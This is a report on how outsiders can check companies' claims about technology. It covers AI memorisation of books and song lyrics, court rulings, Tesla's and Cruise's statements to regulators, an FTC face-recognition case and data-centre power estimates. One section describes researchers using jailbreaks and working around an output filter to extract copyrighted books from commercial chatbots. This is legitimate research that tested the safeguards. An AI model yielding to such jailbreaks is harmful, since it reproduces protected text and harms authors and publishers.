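The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that GPT-4 could reproduce dozens of its articles almost word for word. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI argued in reply that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts", fed the model sections of the articles, and "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It added that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way". OpenAI has also called regurgitation, the output of memorised text, "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero".

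OpenAI's lawyers made the hacking accusation in a brief, and it concerns a different question from the one OpenAI had addressed at the Copyright Office. The effort the newspaper needed is relevant to how often ordinary customers will see its articles. But a clever prompt cannot extract a long passage that the model has not memorised, unless the passage is in the prompt or the system looks it up online. Prompting a model with the start of a text is the standard scientific test for memorisation. If the newspaper's examples were genuine continuations, OpenAI's defence is close to an admission that GPT-4 had memorised parts of the articles.

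### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training has encoded that passage in its parameters. Researchers usually detect this by extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage. Extracting a passage too long to be produced by chance is strong evidence that the model memorised it, but failing to extract a passage proves little, because another prompt might have worked.

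Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To find the chance that it will complete a passage exactly, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of the passage's tokens. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a test with the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a 20% chance, and it gave each later word more than 90%. The chance of the whole sentence was therefore at least:

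0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.146, or about 15%

A model that had learned only which English words make sense together would hardly ever write that sentence.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer, so a model must assign a very high probability to almost every token to reproduce a long passage.

| Probability of each token | Chance of completing 50 tokens exactly | Average number of attempts needed |
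|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | About 1.1 quadrillion |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 99% | 60.5% | Fewer than 2 |

### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

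The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. This produced about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was 0.1% or more.

Chance cannot explain passages that meet that threshold, even though it may sound low. When the researchers tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met it. Every other passage had a probability at least a trillion times below the threshold. Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, could complete only the famous quotations in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as verses from the King James Bible.

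Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters released in 2024. The table shows the share of each book that falls within passages the model could complete with at least the stated probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
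| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Pythia is much smaller than the Llama models in the table, and larger models generally memorise more. But at the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised 4% and 6%. Developers' choices also affect memorisation, including how many duplicate texts they remove before training.

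The Llama 1 figures matter most for judging what Meta told the Copyright Office, because Meta released that model in February 2023, eight months before its submission. When Meta cited the 1% figure for GPT-J, it had already released a Llama model that could reproduce parts of a famous novel.

As an estimate of the average, 1% was reasonable. When Cooper and colleagues drew passages at random from the whole of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of them, but it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Copyright suits are about particular works, and an average over 200,000 books is almost no help in judging how much of any one book a model has memorised.

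Completing fifty tokens at a time does not produce a readable book, because the tester must already have half the text. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and repeatedly fed its output back to it, adding chapter headings when it stopped at the end of a chapter. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

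Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the paper, has represented Meta and Stability AI in copyright suits, so the findings are harder to dismiss as the work of the companies' opponents.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and can filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such safeguards work by trying to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States.

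The researchers gave each model a sentence or so from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch | Jailbreak needed? | Cost of the continuation requests |
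|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers needed 258 attempts to find one that worked on Claude for this book and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. They didn't need a jailbreak for Gemini, but they had to work around a Google filter that sometimes stopped its output in early trials.

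The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers chose different settings for each one and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The refusal shows that OpenAI's safeguards worked better against this method, but the model may have memorised more than that chapter.

*Harry Potter* was also far from typical. In most experiments on copyrighted books, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% or less of the text. They recovered over 94% of four books, all from Claude and two of them in the public domain. No model continued the romance novel *The Duchess War* or a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a check because none of the models could have trained on it.

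The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December. All four companies have since released newer models, which may have memorised more or less than the earlier ones.

### Two courts, a week apart

In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

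In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports GEMA's argument that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. On November 11 the court largely ruled for GEMA. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics and that memorisation was itself a form of copying, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

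The judges in GEMA's copyright case against OpenAI compared a model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also stores a work as numbers from which software can rebuild an approximation. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains that they held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output because the prompts were so simple. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorisation.

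In the English case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim that the model's output infringed copyright. It also dropped its claim about training, because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On November 4 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument, because Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works".

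*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the English court on expert witnesses. The courts also considered different models and evidence. The Munich judges could compare ChatGPT's output with the lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claim that Stable Diffusion had reproduced particular photographs. Both courts could be right about the works at issue.

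But the English judge's wording is too broad as a general description of Stable Diffusion. An independent researcher showed The Atlantic how to make the model produce near-exact copies of several dozen of its training images. The judge herself found that early versions sometimes added Getty's watermarks to their pictures, which suggests the model had retained at least one thing that appeared very often in its training data.

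Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had made the opposite claim in public. In a 2022 podcast interview, while he was chief executive, he described Stable Diffusion as 100,000 gigabytes of images compressed into a two-gigabyte file that could "re-create any of those". This can't be literally true, because one of the model's training sets had about two billion images, which leaves roughly one byte per image. But this doesn't rule out near-copies of a small number of images, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data.

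Both rulings could still change. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending in Munich's higher regional court, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25. That court's ruling would bind German judges but not English ones.

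US judges have had weaker evidence. Two ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. In the case against Meta, the judge cited expert testimony that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. That fits the results for *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, but not those for Coates, another plaintiff. The Atlantic reports that researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first sentence of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" and got back more than 10,000 words of it verbatim. The 50-token figure depended on how hard the experts had tried to extract the text.

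### The companies' replies

One of AI companies' two main replies to such results is that extraction takes unusual effort. This is a fair point about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and few customers would ask a chatbot to continue a novel hundreds of times. Cooper and colleagues accept that there are easier ways to pirate a book, and that a user who runs thousands of prompts to get one infringing output should bear some responsibility. Anthropic can also point out that it warned in 2023 that determined users might get past its safeguards.

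The reply is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which continued *Harry Potter* without a jailbreak, and for the song lyrics, which ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. It also doesn't account for how many people use these systems. If a model completes a passage once in a thousand attempts, and a million users happen to type the words that precede it, about 1,000 of them will receive the exact continuation. In a letter to the Copyright Office, OpenAI (2024) itself gave "displaying long excerpts from a work" as an example of a use that would exceed fair use and for which it signs partnerships.

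The other reply is that parameters are not a "copy" in the legal sense, even if a model can reproduce a text. Lemley told The Atlantic that he was unsure whether a model contains a book or only "a set of instructions" for making a copy when someone asks. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* argues that technical memorisation and legal copying are separate questions. The distinction is sound, but it does not justify what Google and OpenAI wrote in 2023, because they presented their statements as facts about how the technology works. The U.S. Copyright Office, which had asked for those statements, was not persuaded. It concluded that if a model can generate a near-copy of a training text that is not in the prompt, the text "must exist in some form in the model's weights" (its parameters). It saw a strong argument that copying such a model also copies the text.

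### Which versions of the claim survived?

| Version of the claim | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models contain no copies of their training texts | False as a technical claim about several models, unless "copy" means a separate, readable file | Near-complete books from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Models do not memorise most of their training texts | Survived | About 0.6% of random Books3 passages for Llama 3.1 70B |
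| Memorisation of any particular work is rare | True of most books tested, but false of some famous ones | *Harry Potter* and *1984* |
| Only unusual effort will extract long passages | True of some models and works, but false of others | Jailbreaks for Claude and GPT-4.1, but simple prompts for the German lyrics |
| Memorised text in a model is not a copy in law | Unsettled | Munich rejected the claim; the English court found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies |

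The hedged statements were more accurate than the absolute ones. Anthropic's admission that a model can memorise portions of its training data was accurate, though "more limited circumstances" would not lead readers to expect a model to output nearly all of *1984*. OpenAI's "on rare occasions" is a fair description of training data as a whole, but an author cannot use it to judge whether a model has memorised a particular book.

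## What do safety regulators, test laboratories and permit offices know?

To check claims about car fleets and data centres, outsiders rely on what companies tell public agencies and on physical traces that are hard to hide, such as cooling fans. Few people can test a fleet of cars or walk around a guarded data centre, whereas anyone can prompt a language model to find out what it has memorised.

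### Tesla's letters about "Full Self-Driving"

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to supervise it constantly. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as one city. Ars Technica puts Waymo's driverless taxis at this level. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

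Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly told buyers and investors that the company's $10,000 "Full Self-Driving" option would reach Level 5. At least two of his target dates, the end of 2019 and the end of 2020, passed with little change, according to Kelley Blue Book. Claims Journal (2021) reports that on a January 2021 earnings call he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year.

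Tesla had recently given a different account to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a November 2020 letter in which Tesla listed things its test software could not recognise or respond to, such as road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. In December, according to The Deep Dive, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams wrote that the company did not expect changes "that would shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system". The DDT, or "dynamic driving task", is the moment-to-moment work of driving. Williams added that the final release of City Streets, the part of the software for urban roads, would still be Level 2.

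Musk's forecast does not strictly contradict the letters, because Williams was writing about one feature, and Tesla also told the DMV that it would develop "true autonomous features" later and validate them before release. But the forecast could come true only if Tesla built, validated and released a different product within about a year.

On March 9, 2021, California DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software at Tesla, about Elon Musk's claims about self-driving. Miguel Acosta, the head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in a memo that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). Acosta also wrote that Musk was extrapolating from the software's rate of improvement, and that Tesla could not say whether the software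 would reach Level 5 by the end of the year.

The memo is an official's summary of a conversation, so the wording may not be Moore's, and Moore was not under oath. It is still strong evidence, because Moore knew the software and was contradicting his own chief executive, and Acosta had no obvious reason to invent the remark.

Tesla's letters are weaker evidence than they look, because Tesla had a reason to call the software Level 2 even if it was close to something more capable. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and permit holders must report their collisions and the occasions when a human had to take over. Driver assistance, which includes Level 2, is exempt. Stanford CIS (2021), a law and technology centre, called the name "Full Self-Driving" very misleading but agreed that Level 2 was at least partly a fair description. The most convincing part of the letters is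 the list of things the software could not handle, because Tesla did not need it to claim the exemption and any customer with a camera could have disproved it if it were false.

Tesla reported about 12 miles of autonomous testing on California's public roads for 2019 and none for the next five years. Over the same period, its customers drove many millions of miles with the software switched on, but those miles did not count because Tesla classed the software as driver assistance. The zeros in the state's records do not mean that Tesla had stopped developing self-driving cars.

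### The state's ruling, and Tesla's taxis

From May 2021, five months after Williams's letter, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". This conflicts with the letter much more directly than Musk's forecast did, because the company was describing its driving software to customers and to the state at nearly the same time. Tesla could argue that "designed" refers to what the system is meant to do one day.

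According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an administrative law judge heard the case against Tesla over five days in July 2025 and found the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. The DMV adopted the findings on December 16 and added that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran and still could not.

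The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and in February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid the sales suspension. Because both sides could present evidence, the ruling is good evidence that the advertising was misleading, but it does not measure how safely the software drives.

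Any claim about Tesla's taxi service needs to specify a place and date. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where service began in July 2025, an employee sits behind the wheel. Tesla runs those cars under a state permit for chauffeured rides, and in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission in February 2026 it described drivers using Level 2 assistance. In Austin, Texas, an employee at first sat in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers with no employee in the car. So the claim "Tesla runs driverless taxis" was true of some cars in Austin in early 2026 but of none in the Bay Area. The Austin service doesn't contradict the DMV's ruling, which was about cars Tesla sold to the public.

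### How Cruise left out the dragging

The best evidence that a company can mislead a safety regulator comes from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

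Staff saw the dragging on the car's video within hours, but the company told journalists that the car had braked aggressively and showed some of them footage that ended before the dragging. Its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the next day described the collision but omitted the dragging. An updated report ten days after the crash also omitted it.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees already knew the car had dragged a pedestrian when the company met the California DMV on October 3. Staff tried to play the full video to officials, but a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, a conclusion in which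 their client had an interest. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

| Authority | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting |
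| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 fine under an agreement to defer prosecution |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it could not carry passengers in driverless cars in its home state without the permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. When weighing a report to a regulator, it therefore helps to know whether the agency can take away a licence, as well as how large a fine it can impose.

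Comparing Cruise's press statement with its crash report would have revealed no discrepancy, because Cruise controlled both accounts and left the dragging out of each. The omission came to light because several agencies were looking at the same crash, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency.

Cruise gave a much better technical account in November 2023, when it recalled the software in 950 cars. A recall notice has to identify the defect, so the company explained that its collision detection could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. That requirement often makes recall notices a better source on what a system can't do than crash reports, which come earlier and describe an event the company often doesn't yet understand.

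### IntelliVision's claims and its test results

IntelliVision Technologies sold face recognition software used in home security products, including a system that let residents in when it recognised their faces. It told trade customers that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on "millions of faces".

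In 2019, 2022 and 2023, IntelliVision had also sent its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes developers' error rates. *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, a complaint the Federal Trade Commission announced in December 2024, compared those results with the company's advertising.

| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
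| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the 100 best algorithms by false non-match rate in December 2023 |
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of their images |
| A photo or video cannot fool it | No testing good enough to support so absolute a claim |

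The false non-match rate is how often software fails to match two photographs of the same person. The ranking in the complaint concerns this error, which at a front door locks a resident out. A false match is more dangerous because it lets a stranger in. The demographic differences NIST has found across the industry are largely in false matches, which are more common for women and for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, among other groups.

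NIST's list does not exactly represent "the market", because developers can submit algorithms they do not sell, and the version IntelliVision sold may have differed from the versions it submitted. But with at least 100 algorithms ahead of IntelliVision's, those differences would have to be very large for the claim to be true. The bias claim was even easier to disprove, because IntelliVision had promised zero bias. Any reliable difference between groups contradicts that, even if IntelliVision's software was no more biased than its competitors'.

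IntelliVision advertised training on both "millions of faces" and "millions of images", and the FTC challenged only the claim about faces. With ten or more altered copies of each person's picture, 100,000 people would yield at least a million images, so the claim about images may have been literally true. Altering existing images is a normal way to make a model more robust, but it doesn't add people from groups missing from the original set.

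Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the final order to January 2025. IntelliVision settled without a trial, so no judge tested the FTC's allegations. Anyone can still look up the NIST results without relying on the FTC, and a buyer could have done so years earlier. But the evidence for the allegations about training data and missing tests was inside the company, so outsiders learned of these allegations only because the FTC investigated.

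IntelliVision did not control the photographs or the publication of the scores, so its NIST entry was much more informative than a figure it had calculated itself. But the company could have avoided the comparison by not entering.

### How to measure a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group estimates the computing capacity of large AI data centres. The group finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for permits. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application may give the number and power of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner's name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that public listings of data centres vary in accuracy, so satellite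 images are a useful further check.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and a large data centre needs equipment outdoors to get rid of it. Epoch counts the cooling units in a satellite image, measures their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

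IT power is the most power the computing hardware can draw. The division is necessary because power supplies and lights also produce heat. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies IT power by a factor, usually 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others, mostly to account for the power that cooling uses.

Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

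The method does not always work so well. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Some Amazon data centres have no visible fans. The cooling estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of values based on other evidence, such as chip counts, but Epoch adjusted its model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 500 megawatts suggests a true value between about 360 and 700.

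If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor accounts for networking and other equipment outside the AI servers. This method is more precise but less independent, because chip counts usually come from the company.

Permits have a different weakness. They record permission and plans, so the equipment they cover may not be installed. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, listed 41 permanent gas turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 site in May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. xAI had permits for them but had installed none, and was running the site on about 59 temporary turbines. The older Colossus site in Memphis had the opposite problem. The mayor said in April 2025 that xAI was running only 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project,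 then published thermal images in which 33 were giving off heat.

### Is Colossus 2 a gigawatt data centre?

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2, in Memphis, was running as the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Four months later, SpaceX told investors in its public prospectus that it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". In September, Epoch still put Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts, which is, on its face, 54 megawatts less than a gigawatt.

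The comparison is wrong. SpaceX wrote that Colossus and Colossus II "collectively" provided about 1.0 gigawatt as of March 31, whereas Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 megawatts for only one of those sites, as of June 15.

The definitions of power differ as well. SpaceX's draft prospectus of May 7 defines "nameplate compute draw" as the number of chips installed multiplied by their "all-in power draw". This leaves out cooling, so it is fairly close to Epoch's IT power. But SpaceX counts chips once they are installed, while Epoch tries to count what a site can already run. The draft also defines "gigawatt-scale" as designed for "approximately one gigawatt or more", which 946 megawatts would arguably satisfy.

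A fairer comparison includes the older site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 340 megawatts. In the table, this figure is assumed to be constant throughout the period.

| Date of Epoch's estimate (2026) | Colossus 2 | Both sites | Company's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | 239 MW | 579 MW | Musk, that month: Colossus 2 is a gigawatt-scale cluster |
| April 6 | 490 MW | 830 MW | SpaceX, for March 31: both sites provide about 1.0 GW |
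| June 15 | 946 MW | 1,286 MW | SpaceX, in June: "1GW+", still for March 31 |

SpaceX's figure for the end of March is about 20% higher than Epoch's for the following week. The difference is within Epoch's margin of error, and chips waiting for power could explain it. For the end of 2025, the prospectus gives 0.8 gigawatts, roughly 0.2 gigawatts more than Epoch's total. The similar gap at both dates suggests a difference in counting more than a sudden exaggeration, but neither source has enough detail to prove it.

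Musk's January statement conflicts with Epoch's estimate for the same site and month, and no reasonable definition of power explains the difference. Even with cooling included, Epoch's estimate is about 335 megawatts, a third of what Musk claimed. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported at the time that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. If Musk meant both sites together, the total was still well short. Colossus 2 also did not reach 1.5 gigawatts in April, when Epoch estimated its capacity at 490 megawatts. Epoch now expects it to reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027.

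Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* was also too optimistic when it forecast that the whole site would pass a gigawatt in February 2026.

Epoch's power estimates for Colossus II are partly based on SpaceX's own figures. SpaceX described a first cluster of about 210 megawatts, a second of 220, and an expansion of more than 400, for running totals of 210, 430 and 830. Multiplying these by Epoch's factor of 1.14 gives Epoch's three estimates of 239, 490 and 946. A researcher who cites 946 megawatts to confirm the prospectus is therefore relying partly on the prospectus itself. Epoch did check the numbers independently in June, when it judged from images that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900. It used the same kind of evidence to date each stage of construction.

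The word "coherent" implies that all the chips can work together on one training run. Permits and images don't show this, so checking it would require network diagrams or records of the run. The claim also became harder to interpret in May 2026, when, according to Epoch, Anthropic, a competitor, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two sites behind SpaceX's gigawatt claim.

SpaceX's wording changed during the share sale. The prospectus uses "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" and the singular "cluster", while the marketing sheet attached to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), filed in June, uses "1GW+" and "clusters". Separate clusters do not have to work as one, so the plural is easier to defend. The plus sign is harder to defend because "approximately" could mean slightly less than 1 gigawatt, and both documents give the same March 31 date.

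In the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached about 1,037 megawatts and overtaken Colossus 2. The estimates have an error factor of 1.4, so Epoch cannot be sure which site is larger.

### What companies black out

Technical records are the ones companies most want to keep private, sometimes with good reason. A diagram of a chip cluster could help a rival or a burglar. But the confidentiality rules that protect these records can also hide facts that outsiders need to judge whether a product is safe.

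A company can ask the road safety agency to withhold confidential business information, including the written account of a crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. These three items are most of what a researcher needs to work out why a car crashed. Tesla has routinely asked the agency to withhold all three, so the public entries for its Austin taxis in 2025 give the date, the place and any injuries, but not an account of what happened. Waymo has let the agency publish its accounts, which weakens the argument that no company could release them without helping its rivals.

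After the Washington Post sued the agency for crash data in 2024, Tesla argued against releasing the data because competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its software performed. The argument is plausible, but it amounts to treating the safety record of a product on public roads as a trade secret. In 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application private, including how its cars handle emergencies, and a judge sided with Waymo.

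The law favours companies in such disputes. Until 2019, most federal courts required proof that releasing information would cause substantial competitive harm before treating it as confidential. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial information can now be confidential if the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

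Agencies also redact for their own reasons. Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* shows that the DMV blacked out one sentence in the key paragraph of Acosta's memo, apparently the one about Musk's tweet, which contains no technology that a rival could copy. MuckRock's *California DMV + Tesla Full Self-Driving* describes another request for Tesla records, in which the department withheld documents to protect legal advice and the candour of its staff's discussions. A redaction marked "trade secret" means that the company probably objected, while one marked "deliberative process" means that officials wanted to protect their own debate.

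A redacted crash account is weak evidence of wrongdoing. If a company redacts every account, it also redacts those of crashes that were someone else's fault, so a redaction is not evidence about any particular crash. It would be more revealing if a company that usually publishes its accounts suddenly withheld one.

The federal crash database can't be used to rank companies by safety, even with the redacted accounts restored, because it records crashes but not miles driven. A company with ten times as many crashes may have driven ten times as far.

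Researchers can sometimes get around a redaction by finding the same event in another agency's files. California publishes collision reports from holders of its autonomous testing permits, including a description of each crash, though the rule doesn't cover Tesla's driver assistance software. Elsewhere, a police report, an emergency call or a lawsuit may contain what the federal entry leaves out. Companies know this, and in 2025, when reporters asked the city of Austin for its correspondence about Tesla's new taxi service, Tesla asked the Texas attorney general to let the city keep the correspondence private.

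## What do companies say when they answer consultations and lobby?

Companies also write to governments to influence rules that do not exist yet. In a consultation, a public body publishes a notice with its questions, a deadline and an address, and anyone may reply. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were slowing AI down, and gave companies, industry groups, academics and state, local and tribal governments a month to answer (OSTP, 2025). Officials do not have to follow the majority of the replies.

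The mix of respondents varies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) lists 161 individuals (36%), 106 firms (24%) and 65 charities and other nonprofits (14%) among the respondents to an Australian consultation on AI. It can also be hard to tell who sent a response. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of the EU's 2020 consultation on AI rules, excludes 460 of the 1,216 contributions because they lacked information about the sender.

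A consultation response is weak evidence for a technical fact. The company chooses which evidence to mention, nobody cross-examines it, and it risks little if it is wrong. Tran and Gueorguieva (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on 40 potential US regulations. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Citation counts don't show who was right, but claims are harder to check without sources.

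A company's response to a consultation is strong evidence of what the company wants, because it might get what it asks for. But the company may ask for more than it expects to get as a bargaining tactic, and it will tend to ask for things that current officials are likely to grant.

### OpenAI's paper on the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. By 2022 legislators were debating how to treat general-purpose systems, which customers can put to almost any use. OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the subject that September. TIME first published the paper in June 2023, with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), along with records obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

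OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but added that customers could potentially use the language model's capabilities for high-risk purposes. The first statement is mainly a legal argument, because the EU's draft AI Act sorted systems largely by their use and GPT-3 had no single use. OpenAI did not tell the EU that GPT-3 was harmless or weak, and its statement about high-risk purposes is a capability claim that hurt its own case.

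OpenAI's technical claims elsewhere in the paper were less careful. It admitted that GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E, could produce text and images that people might mistake for human work. But it called the models only "theoretically capable" of producing the deceptive content that one amendment covered, and believed that with its safeguards their output "does not mislead people". The paper includes no test of that belief and no other measurement of how the models behaved.

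OpenAI made four main requests. Perrigo compared them with the negotiating position that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023. The Act itself followed in 2024.

| What OpenAI asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
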